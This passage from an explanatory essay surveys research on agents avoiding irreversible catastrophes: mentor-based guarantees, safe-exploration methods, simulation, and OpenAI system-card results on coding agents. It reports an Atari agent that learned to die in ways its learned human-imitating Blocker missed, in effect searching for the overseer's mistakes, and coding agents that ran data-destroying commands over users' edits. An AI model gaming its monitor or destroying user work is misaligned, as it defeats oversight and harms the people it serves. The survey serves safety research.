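The mentor only has to avoid causing the catastrophe; nobody has to define it in advance or be able to recognize it. Cohen and Hutter see this as an advantage over systems in which a supervisor vetoes dangerous actions, since a supervisor may not see where a complicated plan is heading. The agent is equally reluctant to cause unprecedented events that would be good. Even so, its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and it calls the mentor less and less often. Cohen and Hutter have no bound on how long that takes, and a computer could run the agent only with a very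 simple set of models.

Cohen and colleagues propose a related remedy for their negative result. Their agent, Mentee, explores only by letting a mentor act, and does so more often when it expects to learn a lot from watching.

### Similar situations, similar risks

Keeping a probability for every hypothesis takes too much computation in a complicated environment. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use an assumption about similarity instead, which they call local generalization. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi^m$ be the mentor's policy. For some constant $L$ and any two states $s$ and $s'$, they assume that

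$$|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))| \le L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

In words, copying what the mentor would do in a nearby state is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in the current one. If $L$ is 0.1 and the states are 0.01 apart, copying the action adds at most 0.001 to the risk. The distance between states has to reflect what matters for safety. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry similar cancer risks, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a suitable distance measure would have to place them far apart.

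Even a mentor and local generalization together do not guarantee that a learner will avoid catastrophe. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks for help on a shrinking fraction of steps can, in the worst case, become almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent cannot use what it learns in one section to work out the correct action in another.

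Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, with $L = 1$. A wrong action then carries an average risk of one in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions knows the answer in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about one in 77,000.

The agent therefore also needs to know that the mentor's policy comes from a class of rules simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which rules in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, rules of the form "brake if the gap is shorter than some distance" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes for a long gap but not for a shorter one. In the 10,000 sections, by contrast, every combination of answers was possible. Plaut and colleagues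 give an algorithm that works if the VC dimension is finite and no adversary can choose the agent's situations too precisely.

The 2025 version combines an ordinary learning algorithm with a check for unfamiliar situations. At each step, the algorithm proposes an action. The agent finds the nearest state where an earlier check made it ask the mentor and the mentor took that same action. If that state is further away than a threshold $\varepsilon$, the agent asks the mentor and copies the mentor's action. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random moments so that the algorithm keeps getting corrections.

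The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each one can be. Suppose a single number describes the state and the agent has a million steps. The algorithm then asks about 32,000 random questions and makes roughly 32 mistakes. The threshold is 0.001, so each mistake adds at most $0.001L$ to the risk. The total added risk is about $0.03L$, or 3% if $L$ is 1. (These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.)

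Plaut and colleagues then extend this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The agent can earn less than the mentor by choosing worse actions in the states it reaches, or by reaching worse states. Because nearby states respond similarly to the mentor's actions, each mistake has only a small chance of sending the agent somewhere the mentor would not have gone. Even if the agent never recovers, it loses at most $T$ in total reward, so an added 3% risk of this means an average regret of about 0.03 per step.

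If describing the state takes $n$ numbers, average regret shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, and so does the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help:

| Numbers describing the state ($n$) | Average regret at 1 million steps | At 1 billion steps | Steps needed to reach 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.006 | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.03 | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.18 | $10^{24}$ |
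| 10 | 0.53 | 0.39 | $10^{44}$ |

With ten numbers, the agent would still ask on about half of its first million steps, and a camera image contains far more than ten numbers. These are upper bounds for the worst case, so a real agent might do much better. The slow progress probably comes from having too many regions to visit in a space with many dimensions, not from irreversibility. Plaut and colleagues note that an earlier bound by Ortner and Ryabko, for environments where every error is recoverable, has the same exponent. Starting with recorded examples could reduce the number of questions, but the present algorithm starts with none.

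### When nobody is there to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that has no mentor but can always decline to act. At each step, the agent sees a situation $x$, described by $n$ numbers. If it abstains, it gets a reward of 0 and learns nothing. If it commits, it follows a previously trained policy and gets a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent knows that committing earns a positive reward at one familiar point, the origin, and that the reward from committing changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance.

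An algorithm that commits on the first step, whatever the situation, can have infinite expected regret. This happens if rewards fall steadily with distance and very distant situations are common enough to make the average distance infinite. Many standard algorithms commit this way because they begin by trying every action once.

Caution cannot help if everything the agent meets is far from what it knows. Suppose every situation lies at distance $T$ from the origin, where $T$ is also the number of steps, and the agent is in one of two possible worlds. In the good world, committing always gives a reward of 1. In the bad world, it gives $1 - L\lVert x\rVert$, which is 1 at the origin but $1 - LT$ in every situation the agent meets. Both worlds fit everything the agent knows, and abstaining gives it no new information, so it has to decide whether ever to commit without knowing which world it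 is in.

If the agent ever commits, it loses $LT - 1$ at once in the bad world. If it never commits, it loses 1 on every step in the good world, or $T$ in total. If a fair coin toss decides which world is real, the agent's expected regret is at least the smaller of $(LT-1)/2$ and $T/2$. With $L = 1$ and 1,000 steps, that lower bound is about 500. Both quantities grow linearly with $T$, so sublinear regret is impossible. The setup is the same as Heaven or Hell, but with a safe door that gives no reward.

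When situations instead come independently from one fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut have an algorithm with sublinear regret. It sets a trusted region around the origin with a radius of $\ln T$, about 14 for a million steps, and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small boxes and commits in each one until the results show that committing there loses reward on average. The agent therefore learns by making mistakes, but only where the known limit on how fast rewards change keeps the losses tolerable.

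Leaving out constants, the average regret inside the trusted region is at most about

$$T^{-1/(n+2)} (\ln T)^{n+1}$$

When a single number describes the situation, this bound is 1.9 over a million steps and 0.43 over a billion. The first figure guarantees nothing useful, because always abstaining would never lose more than 1 per step. The agent also gives up whatever it could have earned outside the region. If the chance of meeting a situation beyond distance $r$ is $1/r$, it abstains on about 7% of a million steps just because they fall outside the region, and still on about 5% of a billion.

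Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their model contains no true traps. A loss of a million is ruinous over a million steps, but an agent with a trillion steps could recover from it. Their positive result therefore covers large losses but not the agent's destruction.

### What each guarantee takes from outside

A learner can often reset or find a path back during practice runs. By definition, it can do neither after a fatal mistake, so a guarantee that depends on resets or return paths does not cover fatal mistakes.

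A finite list of hypotheses is realistic for a machine with known faults, such as a pump that can fail in five ways, but in an open environment the true explanation may not be on the list. Cohen and Hutter's much broader class of hypotheses largely avoids this problem, but nobody can build the agent that uses it.

Mentors are realistic for work that people already do safely. Plaut and colleagues mention a backup driver in an autonomous car and a doctor who oversees AI surgeons. But their guarantee is relative to the mentor, who has to be reliable over the whole run. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe at each step will probably cause one within a million steps. The mentor also has to be available whenever the agent asks, which Liaw and Plaut think may be impractical as the number of AI systems grows. And if nobody has ever made the fatal mistake, neither the mentor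 nor the agent has experience of it. The mentor may still avoid it through understanding, or because their ordinary habits happen to avoid it.

Abstaining requires no expert, but the learner must always have a safe way to do nothing. A surgical robot can refuse to begin an operation, but stopping halfway through might kill the patient. Stopping a car in fast traffic might also be fatal.

Local generalization is plausible for many everyday risks, but the agent also has to measure how unfamiliar a situation is. Plaut and colleagues' proof assumes that it does so perfectly, and they describe this as a major open problem. The boundary between safe and fatal can also be sharp. Someone with a stride of half a meter can safely take one more step toward a cliff from 51 centimeters away, but will fall if they take it from 49. Copying the action from the first position to the second changes the chance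 of survival from 1 to 0, so $L$ must be at least 50 per meter, and the regret bound grows in proportion to $L$. A better measure of distance would place the two positions far apart, but designing it requires knowing where the edge is.

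## Can an agent learn to avoid irreversible mistakes in practice?

Most of the proven methods require more questions, time or computing power than is practical for a real robot. Researchers have therefore also tested less rigorous methods of safe exploration (trying new things without causing a catastrophe). Some of these methods need hundreds or thousands of catastrophes before they work, while others aim for none.

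Nearly all the catastrophes in these experiments are stand-ins, such as losing a life in a video game or falling off a simulated cliff, and the researcher resets the game each time one happens. A method that works after 300 such catastrophes is of little use where each one would kill somebody.

### Why a deep Q-network repeats its disasters

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that predicts how much reward will follow each available action. An agent that uses one usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that such an agent can keep making a fatal mistake no matter how many times it has already made it.

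Their simplest test is a hill with a drop at the top. The player's position is a number between 0 and 1, each move changes it by about 0.01, and each step gives a reward equal to the position. If the player goes past 1, it falls off and the episode ends. The best policy is to climb, and to step back whenever the edge is too close. The DQN quickly learned a policy close to this one, but then alternated between it and always moving toward the edge. Its rate of falls levelled off and did not drop with further training.

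This happens because once the agent stops falling, falls make up an ever smaller share of the data the network trains on. If the program keeps only the last 100,000 steps, for example, an agent that has survived for 100,000 steps trains on no falls. The same weights produce the predictions for every position, so updates for safe positions also shift the predictions near the edge, and without falls in the data, nothing corrects them. Eventually the network again predicts a high value for stepping over the edge, and the agent falls. A table with a separate entry for each state would not have this problem, but realistic tasks have far too many states for a table.

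Saunders and colleagues found the same effect in the video game Pong with a different algorithm. They penalized an agent for trying to move its paddle into a forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen, and made the penalty larger than anything it could earn by playing. After the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to the forbidden move still fluctuated between one in a billion and three in ten, and it attempted the move about once in 80 episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers froze the network's weights and made the agent always choose its most probable action. So a large penalty isn't enough by itself, because ordinary training can erase its effect.

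The remedy that Lipton and colleagues propose, intrinsic fear, adds a second network. After each catastrophe, the program stores the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier states of that episode as safe. The second network learns to tell them apart from batches that are always half dangerous and half safe, so disasters never fade from its data. Its output $F$, the estimated probability that a catastrophe is near, lowers the value that the DQN learns to predict for an action:

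$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda F(s')$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $Q(s',a')$ is the DQN's prediction for taking action $a'$ there. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear. On the hill, where the reward for a step is at most 1, Lipton and colleagues set it to 40.

In Cart-Pole, a standard test in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, an ordinary DQN typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes. With an early version of intrinsic fear, some runs had only a few hundred. In the unsuccessful runs, the danger estimate rose only in the last five moves before a catastrophe, when the cart could no longer recover. The researchers then labeled the last 20 moves as dangerous.

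The results in Seaquest, an Atari game, were less encouraging. The agent with intrinsic fear scored much higher than the ordinary one but died about as often. It died less early on, then switched to a way of playing that earned more points but led to more deaths. This was possible because intrinsic fear is only one term in the agent's calculation, and enough reward can outweigh it.

### One catastrophe of each kind

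A shield is a program that sits between an agent and its environment and blocks certain actions. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) build one from experience. Whenever an action proves catastrophic, the shield records the state and action in a table and blocks that action in that state from then on. Further training cannot erase the entry, because it isn't stored in the weights of the agent's neural network.

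They tested this on a grid where lava sometimes covers the squares between the agent and its goal. The agent gained 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 1,000 for stepping into lava. The shielded agent never repeated a mistake, while every other algorithm repeated at least one within 200 episodes. Only the shielded agent reliably found the best route. Two versions of a risk-averse algorithm made fewer mistakes, but only because they hardly moved.

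Agents can share the table. Ten agents with a common shield reached the best policy about ten times faster than ten agents with separate ones. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars faces 50 kinds of fatal mistake. If every car has to learn each one for itself, the fleet could have 50,000 crashes, but with a shared table it has 50. Sharing does not prevent the first crash of each kind, so it cannot prevent a catastrophe that would destroy the whole fleet.

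The table also works only if exactly the same situation recurs, which never happens on a real road. Someone must also work out which action was the mistake. If a car slides off a bend, the mistake may have been accelerating five seconds earlier, and blocking the last turn of the wheel would not prevent the crash. Shperberg and colleagues assume that the agent is told which action was the mistake, and they point out that experts already investigate the causes of aircraft accidents.

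### Learned estimates of danger

A safety critic is a network that estimates the chance that an action will lead to failure. Unlike a table, it can estimate the risk in situations the agent has never met. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train the critic to overestimate risk. Before each step, the agent proposes an action, and the program accepts it only if the critic's estimate is below a threshold. Otherwise the agent proposes another, up to 100 times. If none passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate.

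Bharadhwaj and colleagues conclude that an agent that learns entirely from its own experience cannot avoid failure altogether, because its critic learns about danger only from failures. Under their assumptions, the total number of failures grows at most with the square root of the number of steps, so an agent trained for a hundred times as long can have up to ten times as many failures.

In simulated tasks such as steering through a maze with traps and pushing a block without toppling it, their method cut the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. But quite a few failures still occurred even when they set the permitted failure rate to zero. Most came early, while the critic was still inaccurate, and the failure rate took about 500 episodes to fall below the chosen limit. The critic is therefore least reliable at the start of training, which is a serious problem for an agent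 that can't recover from even one failure.

One response is to let the agent fail where failure does less harm. In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), the agent visits both safe and unsafe states during a first phase of training and learns a critic that then restrains it while it learns a related task, such as walking faster. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) trains a safety policy in advance, which takes over from the exploring policy when the situation looks dangerous.

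The results depended heavily on how good that safety policy was. With the best one, the agent made no mistakes in three training runs, while with the worst it made more than 25. In the cart-and-pole task, every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the program had detected the danger but switched too late. In a typical failure, the networks' estimates of the danger differed widely just beforehand, which suggests that the safety policy had little practice in those states. This approach can produce zero mistakes, but the engineer has to know before the real attempt whether the safety policy is good.

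### A person who blocks the action

Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent even the first catastrophe. They slowed down three Atari games so that a person could watch every frame. Two of the researchers did the watching, for about four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person watching substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty.

A separate network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the overseer's decisions and replaced the overseer for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, which ran at full speed. The Blocker stayed in place permanently, so it did not matter if the agent forgot what it had learned.

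Oversight reduced the number of catastrophes from more than 10,000 to zero in each game: Pong, where the catastrophe was entering the forbidden zone, and Space Invaders, where it was shooting the agent's own defensive barriers. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the zone.

The method failed in Road Runner, where the catastrophe was dying on the first level. An agent that dies at the right moment gets to replay part of that level, where it can earn more points than on the harder second level. The agent could therefore earn more reward by finding a way to die that the Blocker didn't recognize. With an early version of the Blocker, deaths were rare for 16 million frames. Then the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without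 oversight.

The researchers found errors in the labels of the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker. They spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained the Blocker, which reduced deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. That is a fiftieth of the rate without oversight, but still about 100 deaths per million frames. The 16 million mostly safe frames had been weak evidence of safety because the agent was still changing. An agent learning by trial and error against a fixed Blocker in effect searches for the Blocker's mistakes, and reward reinforces whatever it finds.

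The cost in human labor is the time per frame, multiplied by the number of frames the overseer has to watch for each attempted catastrophe, multiplied by the number of attempts that the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong, that was

$$0.8 \text{ seconds} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

The Blocker had 120 examples to learn from because an untrained agent attempts the forbidden move very often. Once the agent has learned to avoid the move, it attempts it only about once in 100,000 frames. Saunders and colleagues calculate that if the agent had been this careful from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching, or more than 300 eight-hour working days. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from, and watching them all would take at least a year.

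These estimates date from 2017 and would be lower for agents that learn from fewer frames. Saunders and colleagues also suggest calling the overseer only when the agent is close to unfamiliar situations. But they chose catastrophes that were easy to prevent, because a player can avert them at the last moment. An overseer needs much more skill when the decisive error comes hundreds of frames before the disaster, as often happens when a player loses a point in Pong.

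### Inferring the danger from an expert's caution

An agent can also learn from people who never cause the catastrophe. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone is trying to achieve from how they act. It has trouble with catastrophes because an expert avoiding a puddle may take the same path as one avoiding a cliff. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, observe that people still take more care near the cliff.

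In their small grid world, a player near a cliff chooses a direction and a level of care, $c$. The chance of moving as intended is $1 - 2^{-c}$, and each extra level of care subtracts the same number of points. Suppose that each level subtracts one point and that an expert chooses level 10 over level 9. The tenth level cuts the chance of a slip from 1/512 to 1/1,024, a reduction of 1/1,024. Because the expert gave up a point for that reduction, the agent can calculate, without seeing anyone fall, that the expert expects a slip to subtract at least 1,024 points.

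A method that ignored care correctly located the cliff from 10,000 demonstrations but greatly underestimated how bad it was to fall. With information about care, 10 games played by one of the researchers were enough to show that the fall was severe, although the estimates varied a lot. The player indicated the level of care by holding down a key. With a real robot, the program would have to infer it from something like the operator's speed, and an operator unaware of a danger would show no extra care near it.

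### Starting from a policy that is already safe

Recent work has made more progress by giving the agent some knowledge at the start. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that starts with a cautious policy that is safe but performs poorly. This prior policy can come from a simulator or from old recordings. The agent explores with a bolder policy, and SOOPER returns control to the prior policy while it can still keep the agent safe.

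The engineer sets a budget for harm over an episode, such as a limit on contact with obstacles. Before each action, the program adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm that would follow if the agent took the action and then switched to the prior policy. If the budget is 10, the harm so far is 4 and the estimate is 5, the total is 9 and the action goes ahead. If the estimate is 7, the prior policy takes over. (The actual calculation gives later harm less weight.)

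The estimate comes from several neural networks that predict what the environment will do next. Where their predictions disagree, the program adds to the estimated harm, so the agent turns back early in unfamiliar territory. As the agent gathers data, the networks agree more often and it can go further. The bolder policy is trained inside the learned model, where its mistakes do no real harm. A training run ends as soon as the prior policy would have taken over, and the agent is credited only with what the prior policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore gains by finding routes that are better than the prior policy's and safe enough to finish.

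SOOPER stayed within its budget throughout training in all five simulated tasks where Wendl and colleagues changed the physics after preparing the prior policy. They also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tires to reach a goal. In five training runs, the car learned to earn about twice as much reward as the prior policy and stayed within the budget throughout. This is a clear advance over the safety critics of 2020, which needed failures to learn from.

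However, the budget limits only average harm. If a catastrophe counts as 100 units of harm and happens in 1% of episodes, the average is 1 unit per episode, so a budget of 1 would allow it. The method also needs repeated episodes with resets between them, and Wendl and colleagues identify learning from a single unbroken run as an open problem.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) rejects average limits for this reason and requires the probability of catastrophe to be zero. Its safety filter replaces any action that could take the agent to a state where failure might become unavoidable. For example, a car traveling toward a wall at 20 meters per second that can slow down by 8 meters per second every second needs 25 meters to stop. A perfect filter would allow any action until the car was about to get closer than that, and would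 then brake.

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not reduce the performance that the agent eventually reaches, although engineers had often assumed that such filters make the agent learn worse. In simulated tests, their filtered agents had no safety violations during training and eventually did at least as well as unfiltered ones. But the proof assumes a perfect filter, and one designed for dry roads would not be perfect on ice. If ice reduced the car's braking to 2 meters per second every second, the car would need 100 meters to stop, and the filter would brake 75 meters too late.

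### Learning what cannot be undone

Some methods try to recognize irreversible actions without anyone labeling them. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) describes a program that does this by learning the order in which events usually happen. Suppose an agent has recordings in which a vase is sometimes whole and sometimes broken. The program pairs each moment when the vase is whole with each moment when it is broken, and calculates how often the whole vase came first. If it nearly always did, breaking the vase is probably irreversible. An open door would come before a closed one in only about half the pairs, because people open and close doors all the time.

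The agent needs no reward or human label for this, but its recordings must include a vase breaking. Otherwise, there are no pairs to compare, and the network has to generalize from other objects. In one test, an agent using this method crossed a simulated garden without spoiling any grass. It had estimated what was reversible from recordings of an agent that moved at random and had no reason to keep off the grass.

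The order of events can also mislead an agent. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) point out in *Learning to Undo* that an agent that rarely retraces its steps may label reversible moves as irreversible. Not all irreversible actions are bad, since a courier may need to make deliveries that can't be undone. An agent can use an estimate of reversibility to decide where to be careful or when to call for help. In *When to Ask for Help*, for example, a classifier checks whether the robot is already stuck.

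Sorstkins and colleagues use a simpler estimate. For each action in each state, their program records how often the agent gets back to that state within a set number of steps and penalizes actions after which it rarely returns. They combine this with rollback, which puts the agent back in its previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected.

The researchers tested the combination of rollback and a reversibility penalty on a simulated cliff walk with 100,000 episodes. An ordinary agent fell 2.209 times per episode, or about 221,000 times in all. An agent with both features fell 0.004 times per episode, or about 370 times in all. Rollback alone did just as well, while the penalty alone led to 2.378 falls per episode, slightly more than the ordinary agent. The researchers think the penalty misleads the agent in environments with frequent resets.

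The reduction of more than 99% therefore came almost entirely from the ability to undo a step. In the published algorithm, the agent takes the action and observes the reward and the next state before the program determines whether to undo the step. That works for a simulated cliff or a file with a backup, but a real fall would already have happened by then.

### What each method takes from outside

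| Method | Catastrophes in the agent's own training | What has to come from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic fear | A few hundred in good Cart-Pole runs | A detector that recognizes a catastrophe afterward |
| Shared shield | One of each kind | Someone who identifies the action at fault |
| Safety critic | Some, mostly early | A failure signal, and a reset after each failure |
| Human intervention | None in two games out of three | An overseer who sees the catastrophe coming |
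| Careful experts | None required | Experts who already know the danger |
| Safe prior policy | Average harm within budget in tests | A policy that is already safe |
| Safety filter | None in tests | Knowledge of which states are still safe |
| Reversibility estimate | Depends on who made the recordings | Recordings that include irreversible changes |
| Rollback | Attempts that the program undoes | The power to restore an earlier state |

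The methods with the fewest catastrophes rely on people who already know what is dangerous, or on a policy or filter that already reflects that knowledge. Gaining such knowledge doesn't always require a disaster. Saunders and colleagues mention that chemists avoid some substances nobody has ever been exposed to, because they understand how similar ones behave. They suggest an agent might do the same if it learned a good model of the world from the world's safe regions. Wendl and colleagues' race car got its first safe policy from a simulator based on the physics of driving, where it could hit the tires any number of times without damage.

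## Can simulation supply the missing episodes?

A simulator is a program that calculates what would happen after each action. To train a self-driving car on fatal crashes, an engineer puts a virtual car in virtual traffic and lets the policy steer. Many times a second, the program updates every vehicle's position. If two vehicles collide, it subtracts a penalty, ends the episode and resets everything to the start. The agent has been scored on the crash and can act again, so the crash has become an ordinary training episode.

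Simulation can also supply outcomes that come too late or happen only once. A program can run through thirty years of asbestos exposure in a second and include the lung disease in the score, or simulate a one-time event a million times. But training then reinforces responses to the simulated outcome, which help in reality only if that outcome is similar enough to the real one. Engineers call the difference between how a simulator and the real world behave the simulation gap.

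### Making disasters common

A disaster is as rare in a faithful simulator as it is in reality. In the earlier gamble, accepting always earns 1 point but carries a one-in-a-million chance of a 10-million-point penalty. An agent in a faithful simulator would still need about 100 million attempts to estimate the disaster's frequency with a typical error of 10%. That many attempts take little computation when each is a one-step gamble, but a great deal when each is a detailed simulation of a drive.

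Importance sampling avoids most of this work. The engineer makes the disaster common in the simulator, then gives each result a weight that corrects for the change. If an outcome $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in reality and $q(x)$ in the simulator, its weight is $p(x)/q(x)$. The weighted average comes out right because the $q$'s cancel:

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,R(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,R(x)$$

Here $R(x)$ is the reward for outcome $x$. If the engineer raises the disaster rate in the gamble from one in a million to 10%, each disaster gets a weight of 0.000001/0.1, or 1/100,000, so a penalty of 10 million counts as 100. In 1,000 accepted gambles there will be about 100 disasters, which add up to a loss of 10,000, or 10 per gamble, the true expected loss. The uneventful gambles get a weight of about 1.11 because they are less common than in reality, and the average reward for accepting is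 −9, the correct value.

The average policy update is also correct. If the policy accepts the gamble half the time, an uneventful gamble now pushes the policy by about +0.56 and a disaster pushes it by about −50. There are nine uneventful gambles for every disaster, so the average push is −4.5. About 1,000 simulated gambles give the accuracy that would otherwise require 100 million.

Long episodes are harder because the weight for a drive is the product of the weights for its steps. Suppose the engineer changes the probabilities at every step, so that each step's weight is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. After 100 steps the average weight is still 1, but the typical drive has a weight of less than one in a million. A few drives with very large weights account for nearly all of the average, and a sample that misses them will give an estimate close to zero. It is therefore better to change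 the probabilities only at the few moments that decide whether there is a crash.

### The rate is an input

Now suppose the true disaster rate is one in 100 million. The expected loss is then 0.1 per gamble, so accepting is worth +0.9 on average and the agent should accept every time. The correct weight for a simulated disaster is one in 10 million, so each one should count as −1 instead of −100.

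The simulated gambles would look the same in both cases, with about 100 disasters in every 1,000. Only the weight differs, and the engineer calculated it from a rate obtained outside the simulator. Running the simulator for longer makes the answer more precise but won't correct a wrong rate. If the engineer enters one in a million when the true rate is lower, the agent will learn to decline a gamble it should accept.

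A simulator can sometimes estimate the rate of a disaster nobody has seen by combining separate observations of its parts. Suppose a crash requires a car ahead to brake sharply (once in 1,000 trips), ice on the road (once in 100) and a blocked sensor (once in 10). Each of these is common enough to measure, and multiplying their rates gives one in a million.

However, the multiplication assumes the three are independent. If ice also blocks sensors, so that half of all icy trips have a blocked sensor, the true rate is five in a million. Ordinary trips also contain the evidence for this link, but somebody has to think of looking for it.

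Simulating a rare event at the wrong rate affects some learned behaviors more than others. A car should brake when a child runs into the road, whether this happens once in a thousand trips or once in a million. The rate matters much more for choices that weigh a small, certain loss against a rare disaster, such as how slowly to drive past parked cars when a child might run out from between them.

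### Rare crashes on the road

Self-driving cars have been the main test of this approach. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used it in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* to estimate how often a given car would crash. They trained the surrounding vehicles, rather than the car itself, to choose when to make a dangerous move, such as cutting in sharply. Because these vehicles made such moves more often than real drivers do, the researchers used importance weights to correct the estimated crash rate.

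Feng and colleagues made the training "dense" by deleting the moments when nothing dangerous could happen and joining the rest. As discussed earlier, leaving out ordinary data reduces the variance of the estimate. They then tested a real automated car on two tracks, one for highways and one for city streets, while software fed it simulated traffic. The method made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. At the upper end of that range, 300 million miles of testing would shrink to 3,000.

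The estimate is unbiased only with respect to a model of normal traffic that the researchers built from recordings of real driving. If that model gives a type of crash zero probability, its correct weight is also zero, however often it occurs in simulation, so the speed-up applies only to crashes that the model already allows.

Researchers can compare a simulator's crashes with real ones where enough real crashes have occurred. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, trained a model on vehicle paths through a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The rate, types and severity of its simulated crashes were close to those in the crash records. This agreement is better evidence of realism than lifelike pictures would be. But the model includes a tunable component that accepts or rejects possible crashes, so the agreement on the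 crash rate is partly a result of calibration. The agreement is also little evidence that the model would be realistic about a kind of crash that has never happened at that roundabout.

In 2021, Waymo researchers published reconstructions of 72 fatal crashes in and around Chandler, Arizona, in which they replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but human drivers caused every crash in the set, so the records would not include a mistake that only a machine would make, such as misreading a reflection.

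More recent simulators learn how the world behaves from video instead of relying on rules that engineers write. In February 2026, Waymo announced a "world model" of this kind, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates what the car's cameras and laser sensors would record, and engineers can change the scene by describing what they want. Waymo's examples included a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant in the road. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam recording into a simulation, so a recording of one accident can be used to create thousands of training episodes.

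Because the model learned from a huge variety of video, it may reproduce effects that no engineer would have thought to program. It may also generate a flood that looks right but get the behavior of a car's tires wrong, since videos of floods contain little evidence about tires. The model can generate an elephant, but we can't infer from that how often to expect one. Waymo's announcement included examples of generated events but did not compare their frequency or physics with those of real crashes.

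Waymo's low rate of serious crashes suggests that heavy use of simulation is compatible with safe driving. The crash rate cannot show how much simulation contributed, because the cars also benefit from more sensors, extensive real driving and software updates after each mishap.

### A simulated user for coding agents

A second test comes from coding agents, which are language models that write software and run commands on a computer. Their disasters often involve the loss of somebody's work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) warns that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run a command that destroys data. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made while the models were working.

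OpenAI therefore added a second model to the reinforcement learning to simulate a user. During each episode, the simulated user made changes that conflicted with the agent's, and the agent received a reward if it did not undo them. Because the user and the files were artificial, the agent could destroy the user's work any number of times without anyone losing anything.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes the same training for the next model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes added prompt instructions that tell the agent to ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI also trained agents to undo their own changes after long tasks while leaving the simulated user's work alone. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI then dropped the extra cautious prompting and relied on training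 instead.

OpenAI measured the results with a test of whether models avoid destructive actions, scored from 0 to 1:

| Model | Score | What OpenAI reports about it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | Earlier model, for comparison |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | Earlier model, for comparison |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | Trained with a simulated user |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | Same training |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | Same training, with cautious prompting |
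| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | Cautious prompting |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 (0.88 when retested) | Also trained to undo only its own changes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | No extra cautious prompting |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | Smaller model, no extra prompting |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | Smallest model, no extra prompting |

The scores rose while OpenAI was using the simulated user, but the largest single increase, from 0.76 to 0.88, came when the company also changed the prompt. When it removed the extra prompting, the score fell again. Training probably caused some of the improvement, but we can't tell how much from the published numbers because the models also differed in many other ways.

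Even inside the simulator, what a model learned on one task did not reliably carry over to another. In OpenAI's second, harder test, an agent had to undo its own work at the end of a long task without disturbing the user's changes. GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 0.88 on the first test, scored 0.08 for preserving the user's work on the second. GPT-5.5, after training on this kind of task, scored 0.57.

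### Deleted home folders

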